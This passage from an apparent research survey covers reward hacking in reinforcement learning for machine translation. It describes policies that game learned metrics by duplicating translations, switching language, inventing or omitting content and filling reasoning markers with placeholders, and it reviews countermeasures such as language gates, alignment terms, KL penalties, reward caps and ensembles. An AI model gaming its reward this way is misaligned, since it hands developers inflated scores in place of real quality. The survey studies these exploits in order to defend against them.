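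*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared penalising answers that exceeded a length limit with masking them, which excludes them from training. Masking helped at a limit of about 8,000 tokens, made little difference at 24,000, and did worse than a penalty at 32,000. When the limit is tight, a penalty lowers the reward for many answers whose only fault is being unfinished. For translation, this suggests penalising outputs in the wrong language where detectors are reliable, and masking translations that fail a strict length limit, since many of them may be good.

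## Adding checks for language, coverage and wording

The rule from He and colleagues checks only the length and language of a translation, and a bad translation can pass both checks. Liu and colleagues encountered several exploits at once when they trained language models to raise their scores on MetricX-24, which rates translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). Their reward, WALAR, leaves the metric unchanged and adds checks on language and word correspondence. Training runs with some of the checks removed show how one exploit can replace another.

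The table lists four bad outputs for an English sentence about the safety of gymnasts. The requested language was Chinese.

| Output | MetricX score |
|---|---|
| A Chinese translation followed by a copy of itself | −2.91 |
| A Korean translation | −2.36 |
| A paraphrase in English | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry | −2.05 |

MetricX's scale follows MQM, which deducts 5 points for a major error, so all four outputs scored better than a translation should if its only error is a mistranslated verb. Some cases were worse. When a French sentence should have been translated into German, an Italian translation scored −0.35 and a French paraphrase scored −0.37. xCOMET had similar problems and scored the Korean translation 97.90 out of 100. Policies trained on such scores also learned to leave content out.

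The self-copying exploit depends on the input format of the two metrics, MetricX and xCOMET. Both can work with or without a reference. When a reference is included, it follows the source and the translation in a single input text. An output that contains its translation twice therefore produces the sequence source, translation, translation, which looks like an input whose reference matches perfectly. In the gymnastics example, the policy put a line meaning "Chinese translation:" before the copy. The translation it copied was poor and rendered "gymnastics" as sport in general.

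A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, repeated itself in 100% of its outputs after training on the QE score alone. The 8-billion-parameter models did not, perhaps because they rarely repeated themselves before this training. CometKiwi does not use a reference, so it should not have this weakness.

### How WALAR computes the reward

1. MaskLID, a tool for mixed-language text, finds words that are not in the main language of the translation and masks them.
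2. GlotLID, a language detector that covers more than 1,600 languages, identifies the language of the translation. If it is not the requested one, the reward is −25 and the remaining steps do not matter.
3. MetricX scores the translation without a reference.
4. A word aligner measures how well the source and the masked translation y′ correspond. This score, F, has a weight of 20.

The result is

r(x, y) = −25 if the language is wrong, and MetricX(x, y) + 20 · F(x, y′) otherwise

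For the alignment, BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model, turns each word into a vector that reflects its context. A source word and a translated word form a pair if their similarity passes a threshold in both directions. With m source words, n translated words and a pairs, precision is a/n, recall is a/m, and the F1 score that combines them is

F = 2a / (m + n)

Suppose a 20-word source has a 20-word translation with 18 pairs. F is then 0.9, which adds 18 points to the reward. If the policy adds 20 invented words that match nothing in the source, F drops to 0.6 and the bonus to 12. Leaving out half of the translation, which leaves 10 words and 9 pairs, also gives a bonus of 12. Either change lowers the reward by 6 points, more than the MQM penalty for a major error.

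The masking step is meant to stop a policy from raising F by copying source words, since an untranslated word aligns perfectly with itself. In preliminary experiments, GlotLID alone often failed to detect output that mixed copied source words with translated text.

The formula may still reward repetition. It counts pairs, so if a translation appears twice, each source word could pair with both copies. In the example, that would give 36 pairs, an F of 1.2 and a bonus of 24 instead of 18. The published runs do not show whether a model could raise its bonus this way in practice, because they tested the alignment term on models that did not repeat their translations even without it.

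In GRPO, the gate also means that the policy learns nothing from a sentence if all eight candidates are in the wrong language, because they all receive −25. This is one reason it makes sense that Liu and colleagues trained only on language directions that the starting model could already translate a little, with an spBLEU score between 1 and 20. Measuring spBLEU requires human translations, which many languages lack, but training without this filter lowered the final score by only about 0.25 points.

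### One exploit replaces another

The main experiments used 254,000 untranslated sentences and LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model that covers about 100 languages. The table compares that model with three versions of it trained on different rewards. Each spBLEU score is an average over 1,414 translation directions, into and out of seven languages.

| Reward | Outputs in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU |
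|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 17.3 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| MetricX and language gate | 3.96% | 79.1 | 13.0 |
| Full WALAR | 4.44% | 65.2 | 19.5 |
| Human references, for comparison | 0% | 62.0 | |

With MetricX alone, the model nearly stopped translating into the requested language. Training could reinforce wrong-language translations from the beginning because they already made up almost 8% of the starting model's output.

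The language gate fixed the wrong-language outputs, but the model still scored about 4 spBLEU points lower than before training. Counting only wrong-language outputs would have missed this loss. Liu and colleagues attribute it to over-translation, meaning that the model adds content that is not in the source. The output lengths support this only partly. The gated model's outputs were 27% longer than the references, but the starting model's were 34% longer. A few very long outputs may have inflated the starting model's average, while the gated model may have padded many translations slightly.

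Adding the alignment term brought the average output length to within about 5% of the references and raised spBLEU above the starting model's. xCOMET alone would not have shown that the term was needed, because its average fell slightly, from 71.9 for the gated model to 71.3 for full WALAR, even when every output in the wrong language was given the minimum score.

### How much weight the alignment term should have

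Liu and colleagues also trained the model with six weights on the alignment term and compared the results on a validation set. The MetricX and xCOMET scores again include the penalty for the wrong language.

| Weight | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 73.58 | −4.38 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 73.99 | −4.82 |
| 10 | 19.21 | 73.44 | −5.17 |
| 15 | 19.55 | 72.85 | −5.15 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 72.53 | −5.27 |
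| 25 | 16.66 | 71.09 | −5.35 |

The best weight is 20 on spBLEU, 5 on xCOMET and 0 on MetricX. Liu and colleagues chose 20. They trusted spBLEU more because it follows fixed rules, whereas training had directly optimised a neural metric, which might have inflated neural scores in general.

That is a good reason to distrust MetricX here, but spBLEU is not neutral either. The alignment term favours word-by-word translations, which may also overlap more with a reference than freer ones. A weight of 5 brings 80% of the spBLEU gain and has the highest xCOMET score. It looks safer than 20, which is close to the sharp drop at 25, where all three metrics fall, possibly because the policy has started to exploit the aligner. Human ratings of the models trained with weights of 5 and 20 would help settle the question.

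### Evidence from people and other metrics

Native speakers compared translations from the WALAR model and the starting model in two language pairs, without knowing which model had produced which. For English–Kannada, they preferred WALAR's translation in 51% of cases and the starting model's in 10%. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 24%. These results show that the whole procedure improved translation, but they don't separate the effects of its parts.

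Much of the automatic evidence depends on GlotLID, which also decided which outputs failed the gate in training. In the test, GlotLID measured wrong-language outputs and triggered the penalties in the xCOMET and MetricX scores. The average score from a judge based on Gemini 3 Flash rose from 57.25 to 67.03, but GlotLID filtered those outputs too. If GlotLID mistook a closely related language for the requested one, the output would therefore pass in both training and the test. The rise in spBLEU is better evidence that such outputs were not widespread, because text in a related language would match fewer word pieces in the reference.

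The improvement in spBLEU also varied between models, with gains of 2.2 points for LLaMAX, 1.0 for TranslateGemma-4B and 0.5 for Qwen3-8B. LLaMAX achieved about 70% of its gain without reinforcement learning when it was fine-tuned on the translation with the highest WALAR reward out of 32 sampled for each sentence.

A comparison with NLLB-200-1.3B, the older translation model from He and colleagues' experiments, suggests that some inflation remains. NLLB and LLaMAX with WALAR had almost the same xCOMET score (71.2 and 71.3), but NLLB's spBLEU score was much higher (24.3 against 19.5). Part of the difference might arise because the spBLEU average includes languages that xCOMET does not support.

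### Adding word overlap to a learned metric

Where human reference translations are available, BLEU, a word-overlap metric, can replace several separate checks. Text in the wrong language, or a hotel review unrelated to the source, shares few word sequences with the reference and scores near zero. The extra words in a padded or doubled translation match nothing in the reference and lower the score. BLEU also penalises short outputs, which discourages omissions.

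*Translation with Thought*, a July 2026 study of models that reason longer about harder sentences, compared several such rewards. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 sentence pairs from ten domains. With only COMET or CometKiwi as the reward, the learned score rose while BLEU fell rapidly. The study attributes the drop in BLEU to vague paraphrases and copied words but does not count them, so harmless rewording may explain some of it. When the reward was the sum of BLEU and COMET, both scores improved.

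Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) give fuller figures in *MT-R1-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 13,130 English–Chinese and Chinese–English examples, using BLEU, CometKiwi or their sum as the reward. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Direction and reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese, starting model | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
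| English–Chinese, BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| English–Chinese, CometKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| English–Chinese, both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |
| Chinese–English, starting model | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| Chinese–English, BLEU | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
| Chinese–English, CometKiwi | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| Chinese–English, both | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |

Training on BLEU or CometKiwi alone could raise that metric's score while lowering the other. Training on their sum raised all three scores in both translation directions. It also produced higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU alone, including with the 3-billion-parameter model, possibly because BLEU barely distinguishes between candidates that share few phrases with the reference, so CometKiwi helps the policy improve until BLEU becomes informative.

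The combination scored 2.6 CometKiwi points and 3.0 xCOMET points lower on English–Chinese than training on CometKiwi alone. It is unclear whether readers would notice the difference, because Feng and colleagues evaluated their translations only with automatic metrics, and xCOMET belongs to the same family as CometKiwi and may share its errors.

Adding an overlap metric does not stop the learned part of the reward from becoming inflated. Shen and colleagues used the sum of CometKiwi and chrF++ as the reward for English–Turkish. On the WMT 2024 test set, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.14 on CometKiwi, matching the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 (68.13). But it was 4.3 points behind on xCOMET and 8.2 behind on chrF++, even though chrF++ was part of the reward. The most likely explanation is that training raised the CometKiwi score more than it improved the translations.

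The 14-billion-parameter model in *Translation with Thought* had a higher average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi than DeepSeek-R1, both on the domains used in training and on new ones. Two of these metrics had served as the reward. Professional translators preferred DeepSeek-R1 in 47% of comparisons and the smaller model in 41%. This difference could be due to chance, since the evaluation used only 100 source sentences, but it does not confirm the smaller model's lead on the metrics.

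### Good translations that BLEU discourages

BLEU combines the shares of a translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference. A 20-word translation that is identical to the reference except for a wrong year in the middle scores 86. It gets the same score if the only difference is a harmless synonym in that position. A correct translation with three synonyms spread through the sentence scores 54.

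If a reward adds BLEU and COMET on scales from 0 to 1, COMET would have to score the correct translation 0.32 higher than the one with the wrong year for the correct one to get the higher reward. A difference that large is unlikely, because the older COMET metrics responded so little to wrong numbers in Amrhein and Sennrich's tests. Among translations worded almost the same as the reference, BLEU will favour the one with the right number, but it also pushes the policy towards the reference's wording.

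Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, argue that this pressure does more harm than good. They trained Qwen3-4B on Tibetan–Chinese translation with a reward for similarity in meaning, measured by comparing embeddings of the output and reference. A simple script check added a bonus if the output did not mix languages. The table shows the average similarity after training with different rewards.

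| Reward | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity and language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, embedding similarity and language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and embedding similarity | 0.231 |

The last row is strong evidence for the language check, because without it the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese, even though BLEU was part of the reward. The evidence against BLEU is weaker, because success was measured with the same similarity score used as the reward, which favours a model trained only to raise that score. Adding embedding similarity to BLEU and the language check also unexpectedly lowered the similarity score, from 0.638 to 0.618. Differences of that size may partly reflect chance variation between runs.

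Training with the embedding reward and the language check also raised BLEU, from 0.395 to 0.452, so a semantic reward does not always push wording away from the reference. Zhang and colleagues also tried a length constraint, but it did not improve the translations, and it lowered the model's score on a Chinese reading test by about 2 points.

Changing the reference can also reduce the pressure towards one wording. *RL from Teacher-Model Refinement* (2025) uses a stronger teacher model to revise each of the policy's translations. The reward combines COMET with the edit distance, the number of changes between the translation and its revision. If the teacher leaves a good paraphrase unchanged, the policy isn't penalised for wording it differently from a human translator. The quality of the reward then depends on the teacher, which may overlook errors or rewrite sentences that were already good.

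For languages with no translated text, *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) averages CometKiwi with LaBSE, an embedding model that compares the meaning of the source and the translation. LaBSE is meant to catch fluent but unfaithful translations. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.528 over 5,060 translations, so LaBSE adds information. But an untranslated copy of the source has a LaBSE similarity of exactly 1, the highest possible, so this combination still needs a language check.

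### Flat penalties for degenerate output

Shen and colleagues handle the most obvious failures separately from the quality score. Their method, PEGRL, has the policy translate a sentence and then edit its own draft. Any draft or edit that is repetitive or too long gets a flat reward of −1. Since ordinary rewards are never negative, these outputs always rank below the rest.

Another rule is meant to stop the policy from simply returning its draft unchanged. An unchanged draft receives zero reward if its estimated quality is below 0.95. This threshold seems too high. The estimate appears to come from CometKiwi, and if so, almost every draft falls below 0.95, because even GPT-5.2's translations into Finnish and Turkish averaged between 0.69 and 0.87. The rule therefore encourages the policy to alter drafts that need no changes.

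*Translation with Thought* uses a graded penalty instead, equal to the share of repeated 20-token sequences in the model's written reasoning. The penalty had little effect on quality. Removing it lowered the average score on familiar domains from 64.77 to 64.52 and made the reasoning about 8% longer.

A model can exploit even a fixed rule. Feng and colleagues gave a flat reward of −3 to any response that did not put its reasoning and its translation between the correct markers. Llama and Tower models often learned to put placeholder text where the reasoning should have been, which satisfied the rule because it checked only the markers. The damage was small, because a Qwen model trained without any written reasoning translated about as well as one trained with it.

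## Capping the reward and limiting the optimisation

A check on language or coverage works only against errors its designers foresaw. Developers can also limit the optimisation without knowing how the policy will exploit the metric. They can stop training early, penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model, or transform the reward so that very high scores earn little more than high ones.

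### Stopping before quality falls

Early stopping keeps the version of the policy from the training step

t* = argmax Q̂(t), over the saved steps t

where Q̂(t) is an estimate of quality that plays no part in training, such as human ratings or an unrelated metric. The method assumes that Q̂ falls when true quality does, that developers measure it often enough to catch the peak, and that the peak lies above the starting point.

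These assumptions can fail. COMET gave no early warning in the BLEURT run that ended in hotel reviews, and the worst of He and colleagues' runs never improved on its starting point. A single stopping point may also not suit every language, because quality can still be improving in some when it collapses in others.

Sampling fewer candidates in best-of-n is the equivalent of stopping early. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that true performance under this kind of optimisation has a single peak. It also describes an algorithm that estimates where the decline begins.

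### Turning the peak into a target

When a reward combines several scores, it is harder to stop training in time, because each score may stop tracking quality at a different point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) proposed an early solution in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One was METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also accepts synonyms. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the model's reply had the same intent as the human reply, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures in place of human ratings.

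When the researchers trained against either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They called the reward's value when the evaluation score peaked its proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best combination of values differed from the two proxy points found separately. The researchers therefore fitted a surface to the results of all the runs and used the combination at its highest point.

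These values θᵢ then became targets. The policy had to stay as close as possible to the starting model while its average vᵢ on each reward hit θᵢ. The usual way to solve such a problem is to give each target a multiplier μᵢ and optimise

−KL + Σ μᵢ (vᵢ − θᵢ)

Training raises the multiplier μᵢ while the score is below its target and lowers it while the score is above. The multiplier can become negative, and any further rise in the score then reduces the policy's reward, whereas with a fixed weight it would keep increasing the reward.

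The constrained policy achieved a better evaluation score than PPO with fixed weights and was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner, and targets 10% too high let the policy optimise past the peak. Finding the targets took 10 runs, as many as the researchers allowed for tuning PPO's weights. Another version searched for them during a single longer run and did well, though the range of possible targets was so narrow that the initial ones may already have been reasonable.

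The method still needs some measure of true quality, as early stopping does. It also constrains only averages, so a translation model could meet its target by mixing a few exploits with mediocre translations. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model. *IR³* (2026) uses a similar multiplier, but splits the learned reward into a clean part and an exploit-linked part, and strengthens the penalty when the exploit-linked part exceeds a ceiling. This is more precise, but someone must first identify which part is linked to exploits.

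### Penalising distance from the starting model

With a KL penalty, the policy p maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective is

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, compares two outputs under this formula:

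p(y₁) / p(y₂) = p₀(y₁) / p₀(y₂) · exp( (r₁ − r₂) / β )

An output that starts 100 times rarer than another therefore needs a reward β · log 100, or 4.6β, higher to become equally common. The table applies the formula to an exploit that scores 1 point higher than every other output.

| β | Final share, if the exploit starts at 1% | Final share, if it starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
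| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 69% |

The penalty depends on the metric being reliable near the starting model and less reliable further from it. This assumption fails if the starting model already produces an exploit. The right β also depends on the reward's scale, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which changes how strong the penalty is relative to the reward for a given β.

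A weak penalty may do almost nothing. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) trained a language model using PPO with β = 0.0005. The KL divergence still rose in sharp spikes, and the score from a larger "gold" reward model rose and then fell. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score but improved the responses, as judged by a language model.

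This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty works much like early stopping, since a training run of fixed length can end nearer the peak when the penalty is stronger. PPO also discourages large changes from one update to the next. Gao and colleagues observed less overoptimisation with this indirect limit than with an explicit KL penalty, and could not explain why.

### When a tiny distance allows an enormous score

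The KL penalty is weakest against outputs that are rare and hugely overrated. Suppose that a policy raises its average score by 1 point by sometimes producing one kind of bad output. If that output scores 10 points above average, the policy must produce it 10% of the time, but if it scores 1,000 points above average, 0.1% is enough. With q for the output's share at the start and a for its share afterwards, the divergence is

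KL = a · log(a / q) + (1 − a) · log( (1 − a) / (1 − q) )

The table compares two hypothetical metrics. Before optimisation, the share of outputs overrated by s points is 1/s³ on the first metric and e^(−s) on the second. The second share shrinks much faster as s grows. The last column uses another measure of distance, explained below.

| Points above average | Share needed | KL, first metric | KL, second metric | Rényi divergence, first metric |
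|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 | 9.2 |

On the first metric, a one-point gain in score requires less and less KL divergence as the errors get larger. Nearly all the translations are unchanged, so the extra point reflects no improvement. On the second metric, the required KL divergence approaches 1 and never becomes negligible.

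Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the general result. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if

e^(ts) · P(score > s) → ∞ as s → ∞, for every t > 0

which means that extreme scores become rare more slowly than any exponential. If the starting policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any score M, however high, and any distance ε, however small, there is a policy whose average score exceeds M and whose KL divergence is below ε.

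The proof follows the pattern in the table. It gives the outputs that score above s a total share of c/s, which raises the average by about c. The KL divergence is at most roughly

(c/s) · log( 1 / P(score > s) )

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than s, so the divergence shrinks to zero. If the metric's errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, the true quality of these policies approaches a level no higher than the starting model's.

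With light-tailed errors, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in score. Kwa and colleagues showed that if the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

It matters a lot here whether the errors are independent of quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The metric scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly, but its scores for outputs within 1 point of average have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling outputs with large positive errors, so strict selection leads to outputs at most 1 point better than average.

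The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but training may not find them. Even so, a fixed limit on KL would not necessarily keep training away from them. Kwa and colleagues suggest that once the average score is high, a policy could gain more by making its exploits more extreme and letting its other outputs get worse than by giving up the exploits. They also proved that if the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, selecting outputs with an ever higher score threshold eventually yields outputs no better than average.

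Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on outputs whose probability has multiplied. The version in the table, of order 2, is

D₂ = log Σ p(y)² / p₀(y)

In the example, Rényi divergence grows as the exploit gets rarer and more overrated, whereas KL divergence shrinks. Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on a reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy score more closely in line with the gold score than KL penalties did. However, a Rényi penalty also discourages good outputs that were rare at the start.

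### Do real metrics have such errors?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for chatbots. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35 because the chat model would almost never write that sequence. The KL penalty works well against this kind of nonsense, and probably also against the mixed-script text that COMET-22 scored too highly.

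A metric with a fixed range cannot have heavy tails. If its scores span a range B, the gain in average score is at most

B · √(KL / 2)

On MetricX's 25-point scale, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.01 can gain at most 1.8 points. COMET-22's scores normally fall between 0 and 1, which also rules out very large errors. The older COMET-QE models use a wider scale, but even the 5.60 that one of them gave a padded translation is far from the extremes in the table.

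The theorem does not apply to such metrics, but they can still be overoptimised. In the BLEURT run, the hotel review became the dominant output with scores that a good translation might also get. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed light-tailed, so they suspect that the declines Gao and colleagues measured arose because errors and quality are linked, and whatever attracts an undeserved high score also makes the output worse.

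### Making very high scores earn less

The simplest cap replaces the reward r with min(r, C), so scores above C add no further reward. It assumes that C lies below the point where scores become misleading but above the score that matches the quality the developers want. Fu and colleagues found that a lower cap reduced overoptimisation, much as a stronger KL penalty did.

They prefer a smooth limit, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR):

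r′ = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y_ref is an output of the starting model for the same prompt. An output that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. A lead of 1 point gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 points 0.88, but going from 4 to 5 points adds only 0.01. The reward rises quickly at first, when Fu and colleagues consider optimisation safer, and then flattens. For a reward model trained on pairwise preferences, r′ is also the model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new output to the reference.

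The main test used Gemma2-2B, a small language model, trained with PPO on general instructions. The table gives the results after one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each response was better than the starting model's, and the resulting win rate was adjusted for length. The symbols m and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the rewards.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
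|---|---|---|
| Starting model, for comparison | 50% | 899 |
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised, (r − m)/s | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to between m − s and m + s | 0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid of the lead over a high-scoring reference | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled by the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping may have failed because its limits moved with the running mean, so the upper limit rose as the policy's scores rose. All these runs included a KL penalty with β = 0.005, but it did not prevent overoptimisation of the unchanged reward.

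The contrast between 0.1% and 70.8% overstates what PAR would add to careful training, because the figures compare final versions and a developer would have stopped the unprotected run much earlier. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR improves the best version of a run only a little. It mainly keeps quality high for longer, which makes it less important exactly when training stops. During a second pass through the data, the win rate held up under PAR but fell under rescaling. The training reward also levelled off, which gave a usable signal to stop without an outside evaluation. The timing of that signal made sense, because the reward model's preferences matched the judge's only up to a value of about 0.8, or a lead of 1.4 points.

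Results varied on a second dataset of conversations. With PPO, the win rate of the larger Gemma2-9B fell to zero without PAR but remained stable with it, while Qwen3-4B did not collapse with or without PAR. With GRPO, the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 without PAR and ended near 0.62 with it. Qwen3-4B finished slightly higher without PAR, at 0.84 compared with 0.81. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons from a PAR run and preferred the policy's response in 70% and 71.5% of them, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

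Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit under PPO to its effect on the critic, a network that predicts future reward and becomes unstable when rewards are large. GRPO has no critic, and it undoes part of the squashing when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If four candidates score 3, 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference, PAR compresses their rewards into a range of 0.045, but the best candidate still has an advantage of +0.92, compared with +1.34 without PAR.

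Squashing the reward would not change RAFT or best-of-n, because it keeps the candidates in the same order. A hard cap would affect them only by creating ties.

The sigmoid's effect also depends on the metric's scale. On COMET's range from 0 to 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.525 and a lead of 0.2 gives 0.550, so the second 0.1 adds about as much as the first. The sigmoid therefore barely flattens the reward unless developers first stretch the scores, and they would need human ratings to decide by how much.

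Any cap must apply to each output separately because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, squashing the policy's average score leaves the heavy-tail problem in place. They also warn that a cap can distort a reward whose extreme values reflect real differences in outcome. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a moderate one. In translation, a cap on high scores removes the incentive to turn a good translation into an excellent one.

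### Limits restrain improvements too

When rewards are capped between 0 and B and the KL penalty has weight β, the formula for the best policy implies that no output can become more than exp(B/β) times as likely as it was at the start. If B/β is below log 10 (about 2.3), an exploit that starts at 1% of outputs stays below 10%. The same limit applies to a correct translation that starts at 1%.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this cost with a language model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With those values as rewards and β = 1, the best policy gives the neutral response only 23% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 increases that share to 69% and raises the average value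 to the user from 1.23 to 1.69.

They proved that the best reward within a fixed range has only two levels. An answer gets B if its value is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. The threshold for each prompt is the average value that the resulting policy achieves. They applied a relaxed version while generating answers, not in training, and it won or tied more than 66% of comparisons against other methods on average, as judged by GPT-4. But the proof assumes that the learned reward is the user's real preference. An exploit above the threshold would get the same reward as the best translation, and only B and β would limit how often the policy produced it.

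Developers can also let the policy move further in stages, by periodically resetting the reference model in the KL penalty to the current policy. Each stage multiplies an output's probability by exp(r/β), before rescaling, so k stages should lead to the same policy as a single stage with a penalty of β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the proxy reward roughly matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets. The paper attributes the difference to the path training takes, which the formula ignores. Loosening the limit gradually may therefore be safer than starting with a loose one.

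GARDO applies its penalty selectively, because favouring the output the proxy scores higher does no harm when the proxy ranks the two outputs correctly. To do this, the method must estimate where the proxy is wrong, which was the original difficulty.

A tight limit prevents little improvement in languages the starting model already translates well, because most good translations are already likely. It prevents more in low-resource languages. For example, it might have blocked the large gains that NLLB made on Ukrainian and Czech under He and colleagues' rule. In a low-resource language, a correct translation may start out as unlikely as an exploit, and if the metric gives both the same score, no choice of β or B can make the correct translation more likely than the exploit.

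## Combining several reward models

A cap or a KL penalty limits improvements as well as exploits, because it leaves the reward model's mistakes in place. Structural countermeasures are meant to remove those mistakes. The simplest is an ensemble, in which several learned models score each output and a rule combines their scores into one reward. If only one model overrates an exploit, the others' lower scores should keep the policy from learning it.

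### Rules for combining the scores

With M models giving scores r₁, …, r_M and an average score r̄, the three usual rules are

mean: r̄ = (1/M) Σ rᵢ

minimum: min(r₁, …, r_M)

mean minus variance: r̄ − λ · (1/M) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

The table applies them to four invented translations of one sentence, with λ = 0.5. An average translation scores 0.

| Translation | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
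|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Exploit that only A overrates | 5.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 1.3 | −0.6 | −2.12 |
| Better but unusual | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| Exploit that all three overrate | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

Under the mean, A's exploit still ranks above the plain translation, because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The other two rules rank the exploit below the plain translation, but they also rank the better translation below the plain one, because the models' scores for it differ. All three rules rank the last exploit highest.

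The scores must be on a common scale. MetricX runs from −25 to 0 and COMET-22 from about 0 to 1, so the minimum of the two would nearly always be the MetricX score. The variance rule also depends on the shared scale. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so developers would have to halve λ to keep the same balance.

### Ensembles that share their pretraining

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules using Gao and colleagues' design. In place of human raters, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. Each ensemble contained five much smaller proxies, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. All five started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data, differing only in the order of the data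 and the random starting values of the final layer. Because human raters often disagree, the researchers also ran versions with 25% of the labels flipped.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles ended with gold scores about 30% higher than single proxies when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance rule, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

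Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The minimum and variance rules reduced it but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably. With noisy labels, the variance between the five scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean, but only 20% when the reward included the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently shifted towards outputs that some of the proxies scored too highly. Adding a fourth proxy helped noticeably, but a fifth made little further difference.

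The design probably flatters ensembles. Flipped labels are random, whereas mistakes that human raters share can affect every model in an ensemble.

### Ensembles with different pretraining

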